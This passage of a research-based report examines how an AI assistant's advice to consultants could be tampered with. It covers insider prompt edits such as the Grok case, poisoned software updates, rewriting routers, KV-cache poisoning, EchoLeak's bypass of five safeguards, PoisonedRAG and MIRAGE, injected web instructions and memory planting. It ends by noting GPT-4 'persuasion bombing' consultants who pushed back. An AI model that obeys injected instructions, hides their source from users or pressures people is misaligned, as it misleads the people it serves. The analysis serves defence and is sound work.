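| Answer with a prime number | Qwen3.5-0.8B, school mathematics | 13.4 | 14.4 |
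| Answer with a prime number | Qwen3.5-27B, school mathematics | 65.7 | 15.4 |

The unrelated-looking prompts were very effective at making the largest model choose the first option. If the same happened when an assistant compared bids, the supplier whose documents came first would have an advantage, and nobody reading the system prompt would find an instruction that explained it. But Batorski and colleagues tested multiple-choice questions, not written comparisons. Their prompts for this task also drew on themes of primacy, so they were somewhat related to it. Without a direct command, prompts mostly failed to produce more complicated behaviour, such as answering with a prime number.

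These prompts also depend heavily on the model. One developed for OLMo-3-7B gave 89.7% accuracy on school mathematics, but only 36.5% with Llama-3.2-1B. An attacker would therefore have to develop the prompt on the firm's own model or a close copy, and might have to start again when the supplier replaced the model.

Direct commands have no such weakness. Qwen3.5-27B obeyed the order to pick the first option far more often than the smallest model in the same family, and was about five times as likely to produce a prime number when told to. Both orders made its answers worse. A model that follows its operator's instructions more faithfully will also be more faithful to tampered ones. A commercial model may refuse a command that openly tells it to deceive users, but it has much less reason to refuse a rule about certificates.

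These experiments used GPT-5-mini, older or smaller commercial models, and open models of up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). None used the largest commercial models of 2026. For a firm using a current top model, they show that the mechanism works but not how often it would succeed.

### Altered instructions and real users

Most research on system prompts measures what the model writes, not what people do in response. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that assigned each of 502 participants to one of twelve chatbots, which combined three open models with four system prompts. One prompt was the default. Another told the chatbot to ask openly for personal information. A third told it to help the user before asking. The fourth added empathy, reassurance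 and short stories about other people's experiences, so that sharing information would feel mutual.

The altered chatbots collected significantly more personal information than the ordinary one. The empathetic prompt was the most effective, although the researchers had expected that the one that offered help first would collect the most. Participants also found the empathetic chatbot the least risky of the altered ones, and on many measures rated it almost the same as the ordinary one. The largest model, Llama 3 70B, seemed to collect more than the smaller models without making participants much warier.

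Disclosing personal details is different from accepting a false recommendation, and the participants were online volunteers, not consultants at work. But the trial shows that changing the system prompt alone can alter what users do, and that the most effective prompt may also be among the least noticeable. It also suggests that a model's own training offers limited protection. All three models refused a bare request to collect personal information but complied once the prompt gave them a role, such as a detective building a profile.

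### Employees with write access

An outside intruder has to find a flaw like the one CodeWall reported in Lilli, but the administrators and developers who maintain an assistant already have permission to change it. They may do so for money, out of a grievance, or because they believe the change is an improvement.

The best-known case involves Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions publicly on the social network X. In May 2025, Grok began to raise claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions on unrelated subjects. xAI said publicly that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, bypassing the company's review process for prompts. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not identify the person or say that they were an insider, but its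 promise of measures to stop employees from changing the prompt without review suggests that they were.

In Guo and Cai's terms, the set *X* was very large. Grok brought up South Africa in public answers about other things, and users noticed within hours. An earlier, much narrower change instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added the instruction without asking for confirmation, believing it would help. Users found it in February 2025 because Grok displayed its instructions when they asked. A consultant usually cannot see the system prompt of her firm's assistant, and its answers are not public, so a similar change there could go unnoticed for longer.

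The two cases also suggest that a firm should look for well-meant changes as well as malicious ones. The employee in February apparently thought the change was helpful. A partner who tells the assistant's team to present the firm's own software more favourably may think the same, but the effect on a client's decision would be the same as if an attacker had made the change.

### Shared assistants and borrowed prompts

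Many platforms let ordinary staff create an assistant with its own instructions and share it with colleagues. CodeWall counted far more assistants than employees at McKinsey, and Zhan and colleagues counted more than three million customised chatbots in OpenAI's store.

The person who publishes a shared assistant can normally still edit it afterwards. They could build a useful tool for comparing suppliers, wait until colleagues rely on it, and then add the eight-point deduction. If the firm lets authors edit their assistants without approval, the change would be within their technical permissions, so a log of unauthorised access would not record it. The change would affect only the people who use that assistant, but those may be the people who choose suppliers.

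An author can also spread somebody else's bias without knowing it. Pham and Le consider an attacker who uploads a prompt for, say, a history tutor to a public collection, where users adopt it because it works well on their ordinary questions. At a consultancy, one employee who copies a well-regarded prompt for market analysis into a shared assistant could expose a whole team to the bias. The attacker would need no access to the firm, but would have little control over who adopted the prompt or which model they used.

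### Suppliers of software

A firm's assistant contains instructions from its suppliers as well as from the firm itself. Suppliers deliver their instructions with the software, and many customers install updates automatically, so one altered release can reach many organisations.

This happened in July 2025 with Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant for programmers made by Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS distributes it as an extension to Visual Studio Code, a program for writing software. According to AWS's security bulletin, an outsider used an access token with overly broad permissions to add malicious code to the extension's public source code. AWS's release process automatically included the malicious code in version 1.84. The code contained a prompt instructing the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

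AWS said the attacker's code reached customers but failed to run because of a syntax error, so it changed nothing on their systems. AWS revoked the token, removed the code and issued version 1.85. Customers could not have prevented the release by guarding their own databases, because the prompt came from AWS through the normal update channel.

The attacker in this case wanted to destroy things, which users would have noticed at once if the code had run. A prompt that made the assistant prefer a particular software library would have been much harder to notice. Plug-ins, the add-ons that connect an assistant to services such as a company database or a market-data feed, offer the same route. A plug-in usually supplies a written description of what it does, which the model reads when deciding which tool to use. Whoever maintains the plug-in can therefore add instructions to the context without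 access to the firm's system prompt.

### Gateways that can rewrite the answer

An attacker can also change the text while it travels between the user and the model, without altering any stored instructions. Many organisations send their requests through a router or gateway, a service that gives them a single address for several suppliers' models. It can also spread the load, limit how much each account uses, and switch to another supplier if one fails.

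Encryption does not keep the contents secret from a router. The user's software encrypts the request for the router, which has to decrypt it before sending it to the model's supplier over a separate encrypted connection. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the router therefore holds the prompt, the response and all input and output of the assistant's tools as readable text during each request. Routers normally work this way.

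Whoever controls the router can change what the model receives and what it sends back. Adding a sentence to the system prompt on its way to the model has the same effect as prompt tampering, although the copy in the firm's database remains intact. The router can also replace the model's answer. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) contrasts this with prompt injection, which tries to influence what the model produces. A router can alter a harmless response before a coding agent (a program that writes and runs software on the user's behalf) acts on it, and even the most honest and best-defended model cannot prevent this.

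Coding agents are the most dangerous case because they may run a command with all the developer's permissions, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* points out. A consultant who gets an altered comparison of suppliers can at least think before acting on it, but she can't tell that the recommendation differs from the one the model wrote. Only checking the text on her screen against the AI supplier's record of the response would reveal the difference, and the AI supplier may not keep such a record.

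These two papers explain what a router can do, but they don't show that commercial routers rewrite business advice. A firm's exposure depends on who operates the service. If the firm runs its own gateway, its administrators are again the people to consider. If a team signs up with a cheap outside reseller, that reseller can read and alter everything the team sends and receives.

### Browser extensions

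Browser extensions are small programs that add features such as translation or grammar checking. An extension with permission to read and change a web page can change the consultant's question before the browser encrypts it, or the answer after the browser decrypts it. It doesn't need AI to make a simple change, such as swapping the names of two suppliers on the screen.

An extension affects only the people who have installed it, but popular ones have many users and update automatically, so a new owner or someone who steals a developer's account could turn a trusted tool into a harmful one. If the extension alters the question, the assistant's log will contain words the consultant never typed. If it alters the answer, the log will contain the correct recommendation, and an investigator who looked only at the firm's servers might conclude that she had misread it.

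### Contamination through a shared cache

Assistants also save time by reusing earlier work, which can let one ordinary user affect another. The simplest method is to store finished answers and return them when someone asks a similar question. A false answer in that store can reach later users without the model running.

In *HIJACKKV*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attack a less visible kind of reuse. As a model reads a text, it calculates a set of numbers for each token, known as keys and values, which depend on everything before that token. Servers store these numbers in a key-value cache to avoid recalculating them. Traditionally, servers reuse them only when two requests begin with exactly the same text. Some newer systems also reuse the numbers for a passage when different text precedes it.

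The attacker sends the assistant a prepared text followed by a passage that colleagues often use, such as the company's FAQ. The attacker's text alters the numbers that the server calculates and stores for the passage. When another employee's request includes the same passage, the server may reuse those numbers. The answer then follows the attacker's aim, even though the employee's request contains nothing malicious.

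The attack succeeded in 94% of single attempts on average. It still worked when only 10% of the cached passages matched, and when the server recalculated half of the numbers, as existing systems do to preserve quality. The attacker needs no special permissions, and need not know exactly which model the firm uses because a text prepared on one model often works on others.

But the attack requires a server that reuses its stored calculations for a passage regardless of what precedes it, and shares them between users. Zhang and colleagues name LMCache as a commercial product that reuses passages this way. A firm that runs its own models with such software is the most likely target, because its staff constantly send the same internal documents. The traditional method is not vulnerable to this attack, because a later request can reuse the attacker's stored calculations only if it begins with the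 attacker's text. On a vulnerable server, an investigator could compare the system prompt, the retrieved document and the employee's question with their originals and find all three unchanged, because only the stored calculations are contaminated.

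## How can a document change the answer without anyone breaking in?

A supplier that wants to look safer than it is can write a brochure, publish a web page or send an email, and a consultancy's AI assistant may later read that text while answering a question about suppliers. The supplier doesn't need access to the assistant's system prompt, router or cache. This is indirect prompt injection if the text contains instructions for the model, and knowledge-base poisoning if it only adds false or slanted claims to the shared document collection. Either way, every component of the assistant may be working as its developers intended.

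An injected instruction changes an answer only if it enters a source that the assistant reads, the assistant retrieves it for a real question, and the model obeys it. The chance of success is therefore a product:

*P*(success) = *P*(entry) × *P*(retrieval after entry) × *P*(obedience after retrieval).

If a planted text has a 50% chance of getting into the material the assistant searches, a 10% chance of then being retrieved and an 80% chance of the assistant then following it, it has a 4% chance of succeeding. Most experiments measure only one or two of these steps and guarantee the others. A published success rate of 80% therefore rarely means that an outsider has an 80% chance of changing a particular answer. An attacker can improve the odds by planting many texts.

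### Entry

Email is the easiest way to plant text where the assistant will find it. Anyone who knows the consultant's address can put text into a mailbox that Copilot searches, and a spam or malware filter would not normally stop a polite message about a bid. An attacker can also put the text on a web page if the assistant searches the web.

Getting a document into the shared knowledge base is harder because someone with upload rights has to add it. But professional firms constantly file other people's writing, including bids, annual reports, CVs and client documents. A consultant who saves a supplier's brochure in the project library puts the supplier's words next to the firm's own research, and the search software may treat the two alike.

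### Retrieval

Many early experiments skipped the retrieval step. They placed the malicious text directly in the model's context, or had the user ask about the "latest email" when the attacker had just sent it. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether software would retrieve the malicious text from among many other documents. They used eleven standard search collections, ranging from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each question, they added one malicious text and checked whether it was among the five documents the software retrieved.

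An ordinary injected instruction never made the top five. An order to answer "Yes" to everything has little to do with anyone's question, so a search by meaning passes over it. More precisely, let *E* be the embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and let sim measure how close two such lists are, from −1 to 1. When the assistant retrieves five documents, it retrieves a planted text *d* for question *q* if

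sim(*E*(*q*), *E*(*d*)) > *s*₅(*q*),

where *s*₅(*q*) is the similarity of the fifth-closest legitimate document. The attacker controls the left side, while the right side depends on what else the library contains.

Chang and colleagues raised the left side, the text's closeness to the question, by adding a short string of words or word fragments in front of the instruction. Software found the string by trial and error, measuring the closeness each candidate produced and making new candidates similar to the best ones. The search cost about 21 cents per question with one of OpenAI's embedding models. In most of the collections, strings of five to ten fragments got the text into the top five almost every time. Two harder collections needed about fifteen fragments to pass 80%.

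The size of the collection made no visible difference to the attack's success, but how closely the legitimate documents matched the question did. In the largest collection, the fifth-closest legitimate document had an average similarity to the question of 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. In a medical collection where that average was about 0.64, the attack never failed. A consultancy with dozens of good documents on a large supplier is therefore better protected against false answers about that supplier than about an obscure one, which the consultant probably also knows less about.

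These results assume that the attacker knows the question in advance and can use the firm's embedding model. Strings prepared on a small open model from the Qwen family reached the top five results only 10% of the time when an OpenAI model did the searching, though strings prepared on the OpenAI model averaged 74% across the models tested. With the OpenAI model, a string that worked 80% of the time at the start of a text almost never worked further in, unless the researchers prepared it for the new position. An assistant that splits documents into passages might also separate the string from the instruction.

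A bidder can get its text retrieved more simply, because it has a legitimate reason to write about exactly what the consultant will ask. A proposal headed "Financial stability and supply risk" is close to her question without any added string.

### Obedience

A model may follow an instruction in a retrieved document because of what researchers in 2026 called role confusion. According to this explanation, a model distinguishes the operator's rules, the user's request, its own reasoning and retrieved documents partly by the style of the text, not just by its labels. The model can therefore give a sentence in a brochure some of the operator's authority if the sentence reads like an operator's rule, or treat it as a conclusion already reached if it reads like the model's own reasoning.

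*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that offers some support for this. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models by placing text in an email, file, web page or tool result. An attempt succeeded if the model carried out a harmful action and, in most scenarios, also gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. The most successful of 27 tactics was inserting fake reasoning steps, which worked in 4.3% of attempts, compared with about 3.2% across all attempts. When the researchers reused successful attacks on other models, the best tactics included fake messages from the user or the assistant and fake formatting marks. All of these tactics imitate a role, as the explanation would predict. But the differences are modest, and entrants chose their own tactics, so some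 tactics may have attracted more skilled people.

The differences between models were larger. Attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% on Moonshot's Kimi K2, compared with 1.3%, 1.0% and 0.5% on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A model's ability did not reliably predict its resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on a test of graduate-level science, and across all models this score was only weakly related to vulnerability, with no statistically significant link. The developer's training methods seem to matter more than ability.

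Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios, and all four had models in the competition. The organisers hid the models' names from entrants, which reduced the scope for favouritism, and Amazon's models did comparatively badly.

The percentages overstate the risk from a single text in one respect, because entrants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to trigger. An outsider writing to a consultancy would know much less. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But an outsider can send more than one email. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Real attempts are not independent, since a few skilled entrants had a large influence on the results and some scenarios were much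 harder than others. Nobody broke Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted.

The competition measured harmful actions, but one scenario came close to testing misleading advice. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email in the inbox contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack succeeds, the user gets a normal-looking summary without the deadline. In the same way, an assistant could write a summary in which every sentence is true but a supplier's recent default is missing.

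All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and firms have since moved to newer ones. When the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% against Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% against Opus 4.5.

Attacks can succeed much more often when the model is older and the text is carefully prepared. In one experiment by Chang and colleagues, a single planted email led a group of cooperating agents built on GPT-4o to send out secret login keys in more than 80% of trials. The user had asked only for a summary of emails on a common subject. The researchers also tested eleven open models with a document that ordered them to answer "Yes" to every question. Most complied nearly every time on most collections, and models trained to follow instructions complied more often than those without this training. This is a crude test, though, and a professional would notice the result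 at once.

### EchoLeak: from an email to internal files

The best-documented case involving a large enterprise assistant is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711). In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed Microsoft that a single email from outside could make Copilot leak internal data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and disclosed it publicly on 11 June, saying it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it against real victims.

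*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim Security's disclosure. The victim only had to ask Copilot a question for which it retrieved the email along with internal material. She did not have to open the email or click on anything. After the retrieval, the attack still had to cross five boundaries.

| Boundary | Safeguard in place | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| From outside text to instructions | A classifier that looked for prompt injection | The email read like a normal request to its human recipient |
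| From an outsider's email to internal files | Copilot's access limits, which covered what the user could open | The user could open both, so Copilot put them in the same context |
| From the answer to an outside address | A filter that removed external links from answers | It missed a less common way of writing a link |
| From a link to a web request without a click | None specific to this step | The user's software loads images automatically, so the attacker disguised the link as an image |
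| From the user's software to the attacker's server | A list of approved sites from which images could load | An approved Microsoft Teams service fetched the outside address on request |

The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so nothing in the answer showed that an outsider had influenced it. The victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

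EchoLeak stole data and did not change anyone's advice. But an attacker who wanted to mislead the victim would have needed only the first two failures, which let an outsider's instructions shape an answer that also drew on the firm's own files. The last three failures got the data out, and a false recommendation doesn't have to leave the firm, because Copilot delivers it to the person it is meant to deceive. Stricter rules for links and images would therefore have stopped this theft but not a slanted comparison of suppliers. The instruction to hide the email would do more harm in such a comparison, because a citation to a bidder's own message is the clue most likely to make a consultant suspicious.

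In other ways, too, misleading someone is harder than stealing data. A thief knows the attack worked when the data arrives on their server, but a dishonest bidder might not find out until the client awards the contract. The bidder also needs a person to accept the answer, and needs Copilot to retrieve the email for the one question that matters, whereas a thief can profit from many questions.

### False content without instructions

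A planted document can also work by stating something false, without giving the model any instructions. The assistant must still retrieve the document, and the model must accept the claim as true. This attack is harder to describe as a malfunction, because the model is supposed to rely on retrieved documents.

*PoisonedRAG*, which Zou, Geng and colleagues released in 2024, established the basic method. In its simpler version, the attacker writes a passage that supports a chosen false answer and puts the expected question in front of it so that the search finds it. The researchers reported success rates of about 90% with five such passages per question in collections of millions of documents. Chang and colleagues reported that the method succeeded 58% of the time with a single passage in a collection of 2.7 million documents and the small model LLaMA-2-7B. The method requires the attacker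 to know what the user will ask, and a passage that opens with a user's question looks odd to a human reader.

The attack in *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for the attacker to know the user's question in advance. The attacker also does not need access to the firm's search system or its model. The software starts with a genuine document, uses a language model to list its facts, and writes questions that six kinds of reader, from a novice to an analyst, might ask about them. Next, it rewrites the document around a false claim and includes some of these questions in the text. Finally, it edits the text repeatedly, scoring each version on how close it is to the questions and how well it persuades a stand-in model that has also seen the genuine document.

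The researchers ran 1,000 trials on each of three collections, planting one document each time. GPT-4o mini answered from five retrieved documents. The published success rates cover only trials where the assistant retrieved the planted document, so the last column of the table multiplies them by the retrieval rates.

| Collection | Documents | Planted document retrieved | False answer once retrieved | False answer overall |
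|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical research | 40,100 | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% |
| Financial reports | 2,110 | 99.7% | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| News events | 3,110 | 100% | 74.8% | 74.8% |

These figures are for documents with one false claim. When the aim was to spread false versions of all the facts in a document, the overall rate fell to between 16% and 19%. A single false claim is therefore easier to plant as well as harder to spot, much like a narrow change to a system prompt.

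In the biomedical collection, retrieving more documents did not make the attack less successful. When the assistant retrieved twenty documents instead of five, it found the planted document more often (95% of cases, up from 76%). Once retrieved, the planted document misled the model less often (63%, down from 78%), so the attack's overall success rate stayed at about 60%.

An editing step that rewarded persuasive writing made the planted biomedical document more effective. The document misled the model in 78% of the cases in which the assistant retrieved it, compared with 61% without that step. A demonstration with GPT-5 suggests why. The researchers put a false report about a plane crash on their own website and gave it to the model alongside genuine news. Reuters had reported five injured passengers. The false report said that nobody on board was hurt but two pedestrians were, and it cited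 a nonexistent official press release. GPT-5 identified the contradiction but favored the false report because it named official sources, and suggested that the differences might come from early, evolving accounts.

The researchers describe only two such demonstrations, and they made sure the false page was among the model's candidates. The examples show that a capable model can make this mistake, but not how often it does. They still matter to a consultant, because people also find a supplier report more trustworthy when it has precise figures and references.

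### Would this work in a curated library?

MIRAGE assumes a collection that software fills automatically from public sources such as forums and social media. It is much harder for an outsider to get a document into a library where named employees approve every addition. A planted document could still get in through an employee with upload rights, a stolen account, an automatic feed, or staff who file an outsider's document in good faith. An intruder with the write access that CodeWall claimed to have at McKinsey might also be able to plant passages without approval.

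The attacker may also lack a good starting document. MIRAGE begins with the correct source, which for an internal library would usually be confidential. When Chen and colleagues started from a reworded version instead, the overall rate in the biomedical collection fell only from 59% to 52%. But the reworded version contained the same facts, so the test is weak evidence of how well the attack would work for someone who has never seen anything like the original. A former employee, or a bidder who knows what the firm has written about its market, would be better placed than a stranger.

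A good library should also hold more than one correct document on an important subject. When the biomedical collection held five correct versions instead of one, the planted document misled the model in 63% of the cases in which it was retrieved, down from 78%. With five planted versions and one correct document, the figure rose to 90%. Curation helps if it adds independent evidence and keeps out near-duplicates of the same claim. It may help less with specialised questions, where the firm may have no other document to contradict its only report on a small supplier.

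Other differences between the experiments and a real firm matter less than they seem to. The three collections were tiny compared with Lilli's knowledge base, where CodeWall counted 3.68 million passages, but Chang and colleagues found no link between a collection's size and how well it was protected. Many firms combine search by meaning with keyword search, or have a second model reorder the results. Neither method lowered MIRAGE's retrieval or success rates by more than about three percentage points.

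The choice of model leaves more doubt. Most of the tests used GPT-4o mini, which is weaker than the models that large firms now rent. Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better, giving the false answer in 86% of cases in one comparison, but none of the rates comes from a leading 2026 model. The test questions also had definite correct answers, whereas a consultant who asks which supplier is safer wants a judgement based on several facts, and one false fact might not change it.

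In a carefully run library, a plausible supplier report uploaded by an employee is therefore a more likely threat than an optimised document from a stranger. Writing such a report takes no special software, and it may mix accurate figures with one convenient omission. The experiments do not measure how often this happens, but they show that a model given one persuasive false document often repeats its claim, even when it also has the correct information.

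### What is already on the web

Instructions aimed at AI systems are rare on the public web, and most are not attempts to mislead. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 typical phrases, such as orders to ignore previous instructions. They reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles. They found 9,676 pages with injected instructions on 285 sites among 1.2 billion addresses, or about eight pages per million.

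To study the purposes of these instructions, the researchers added examples from two other search services, which brought the total to 15,387. One instruction can have several purposes.

| Purpose | Instructions | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | 8,894 | Return random numbers |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | Do not train on this text |
| Exposing bots | 3,096 | Include a certain word if you are an AI |
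| No clear purpose | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Manipulating reputation | 1,521 | Give only a positive review |
| Stealing data | 13 | Reveal the system prompt |

Data theft like EchoLeak hardly appears. Attempts to influence what an assistant says about a company, product or person were more than a hundred times as common. They include 1,040 instructions to promote content or products, 502 to write positive reviews and 48 to favour a job candidate. However, fewer people were behind these instructions than their number suggests. One site used the same text on 540 pages, claiming that each page was the authoritative source on its subject and that models should trust no other. All the attempts to manipulate reputations came from 139 sites.

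About 87% of the instructions were invisible to an ordinary visitor. Some were in parts of the page that browsers do not display, and others were in tiny type or the same colour as the background. A consultant who saves such a page for a project could also save the instruction without seeing it, depending on how her software converts the page.

The conversion also affects whether a model follows an instruction in the document. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different instructions, each in four formats. Models followed the instruction in 3.9% of trials when they received plain text, but in only 1.1% when they received the page's code, which often reveals that a sentence was hidden. Small models followed it most often, in 8% of plain-text trials. Commercial models whose developers don't publish their size followed it in 0.6% of trials across all formats.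 In six cases a model warned about the instruction and followed it anyway. Knowledge-base software often extracts plain text before splitting a document, which removes the clues in the code that seemed to help models resist.

The page count is a minimum because a search for typical phrases misses unusual wording, most other languages, and pages that show different text to AI systems than to everyone else. It also misses pages that make false claims without giving instructions, which may be more useful to a company that wants a better reputation. Most of the instructions last a long time. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained one in that copy. The practice may also be growing. Khodayari and colleagues note that Google reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

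### Recommendations planted in memory

Companies have also tried to plant notes in the memory that some assistants keep. In February 2026, Microsoft reported more than 50 prompt templates from 31 companies that were meant to bias assistants' later recommendations. The companies hid them behind website buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. Clicking a button opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in, which asks for a summary but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

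This avoids the main obstacle that Chang and colleagues identified, which is that a planted document has to be retrieved ahead of others every time somebody asks a question. An assistant may load a saved note into many later conversations, whatever their subject. The request also arrives as the user's own message, which gives it more authority than a sentence in a web page. A consultant who clicks such a button in March could get a slightly warmer description of that company in June, with nothing in the conversation to link it to the page.

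The note normally affects only the person who clicked, so this is a slow way to influence a whole firm. Microsoft also counted the companies that tried the method, not the assistants that stored the note or changed their advice because of it. But the templates came from businesses promoting themselves rather than criminals stealing data, and a consultancy may well be evaluating the same kinds of businesses for its clients.

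## Would professionals notice a manipulated answer, and what helps them?

In experiments, most people do not notice when an assistant misleads them, and many follow its advice. But researchers have mostly tested manipulated assistants on online volunteers or students. Studies of working consultants have mostly used assistants that had not been tampered with. The results show how people tend to react, but not how often staff at a professional firm would catch tampering.

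### A hijacked assistant in the laboratory

For *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a test platform called HAT-Lab and recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants for online studies. Each person did three of nine office and everyday tasks with an assistant based on GPT-4o. The researchers put an attack in every task but did not tell participants until later.

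Several tasks resembled work at a professional firm. In one, hidden text in a CV inflated a candidate's qualifications. In another, a false guide in the knowledge base led the assistant to recommend a malicious software package. A third used a ride-booking tool whose description contained an instruction to add $10 to a competitor's fare, so the assistant's comparison favoured the attacker's service. Deducting eight points from one supplier's risk score skews a comparison in much the same way.

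The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the output. Among those who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure". Only 2.7% could also describe how the attack worked.

A consultant can discard a comparison she finds odd without knowing what went wrong, so the 8.6% matters more for her own decision. The firm has more reason to care about the 2.7%, because someone who notices only that an answer was poor will probably blame the model, and nobody will look for an altered prompt. The 8.6% may also overstate how well participants spotted the manipulation. The study had no group with an untouched assistant, and some people would probably have found something questionable in ordinary AI output too.

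Li and colleagues describe the 8.6% as a share of participants, but their tables suggest it is a share of completed tasks. The 183 people in that group completed 549 tasks, and 8.6% of 549 is 47, which also reproduces other percentages in the paper. Across the whole study, 85 of the 303 people, or 28%, seem to have noticed something in at least one task. A person who meets several manipulated answers therefore has a better chance of noticing at least one than the 8.6% suggests. The paper also gives two different sets of group sizes, so the exact percentages may be wrong.

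People missed errors that were easy to check. In a medical task, hidden text made the assistant miscalculate the score of a depression questionnaire and report a high risk for a patient who was not severely depressed. Participants rated this the most serious of the nine attacks, at 4.33 out of 5, yet they noticed something wrong in only 7.3% of cases. They could have found the error by adding up the answers on the form.

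About three quarters of participants said they often or always double-checked AI output, but they noticed attacks about as often as the rest (8.3% against 8.2%). One participant described checking the first few results and trusting the others once those matched. Participants who found the output inconsistent with what they expected noticed attacks far more often (24.3% against 6.9%). Li and colleagues see this as a sign that a questioning attitude protects people. Noticing the attack may also have caused the rating, since someone who has spotted a fault will naturally rate the answer as inconsistent.

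### Did technical experts do better?

IT specialists noticed something in 6.8% of cases and other participants in 9.6%. In the task with the malicious software package, no specialist noticed anything, compared with 8.1% of the others. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that specialists examine the quality of the result but assume the assistant produced it honestly.

The evidence for a paradox is weak. If the percentages are shares of tasks, the specialists noticed 14 attacks in 207 tasks and the others 33 in 342, a difference that chance would produce about one time in four. The paper reports no significance test for this difference. Participants with a master's degree or doctorate noticed attacks significantly less often than those with less education (4.6% against 10.7%), but the researchers reserved some tasks for people with relevant backgrounds, so the groups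 may have done different mixes of tasks.

A more modest reading is that technical knowledge gave no visible protection. The specialists knew about computers, but most tasks were about something else, such as choosing a candidate or a taxi. The study therefore cannot show how a tax partner would react to a false statement about tax, and Li and colleagues say that other kinds of expertise remain untested.

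### Warnings that interrupt

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three warnings. A general disclaimer at the start was the weakest, and only 24% of the people who got it remembered seeing it. A small reminder beside every answer raised the share who noticed something to 20%. An alert that interrupted users when the output was suspicious, and made them acknowledge it, raised the share to 25%. The alert helped much more with some tasks than others.

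| Task | Noticed something with the disclaimer | Noticed something with the interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| All nine tasks | 8.6% | 25% |
| Web search with cited sources | 9.8% | 50% |
| Writing cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Comparing travel options | 7.9% | 15% |
| Handling email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the differences to how much effort checking takes. A user who stopped to look could find the changed spelling in the cover letters or the invented citations in the web search, but a traveller would have had to know the real taxi fare to notice that it was inflated. A consultant comparing suppliers is in a position closer to the traveller's, so an alert alone would probably help her little.

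The alert also depended on the platform recognising suspicious output. To warn staff, a firm would need software that detects manipulation, and that software would raise false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 answers are manipulated, and the software flags half of those and 2% of the rest. Staff would see about 205 alerts, of which five would be justified. These rates are invented, but whenever manipulation is rare, even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms, and people soon learn to dismiss the alerts.

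As an unwelcome side effect, participants who saw the stronger warnings but missed the attack often said they now trusted AI more. Some took the warnings as proof that the system was careful.

### Consultants and a plausible wrong answer

In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants at BCG, though it wasn't about tampering. The journal *Organization Science* has since accepted the study. Some consultants had no AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short training in how to use it. The researchers chose one task because they expected GPT-4 to get it wrong. Consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet pointed to the wrong brand unless the reader considered details in the interviews.

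About 84% of the consultants without AI gave the right answer, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and about 60% of those with both GPT-4 and the training. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites the experiment as a sign that even experts may struggle to tell where AI performs badly.

All the consultants had the material needed to find the right answer, and most of those who worked alone found it. Access to the evidence and the skill to interpret it were therefore not enough to protect consultants from a plausible mistake. A planted false recommendation could mislead readers in the same way, since they see only a confident analysis and not the reason it is wrong.

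But the experiment did not measure how often professionals would miss a tampered answer. The consultants may have relied on GPT-4 because it had served them well on similar work, or put in less effort because a draft was ready. GPT-4 is also an old model, and staff have had three years to learn how its successors behave. Better models make fewer mistakes of their own, so people get less practice at catching errors and have more reason to trust the next answer. It is unclear whether today's consultants would do better or worse on a comparable task.

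*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a later study of BCG consultants by an overlapping group of researchers, examined what happened when some consultants checked GPT-4's facts, pointed out problems or disagreed with it. GPT-4 often argued harder for much the same recommendation, sometimes apologising first and then adding more figures and reasoning. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

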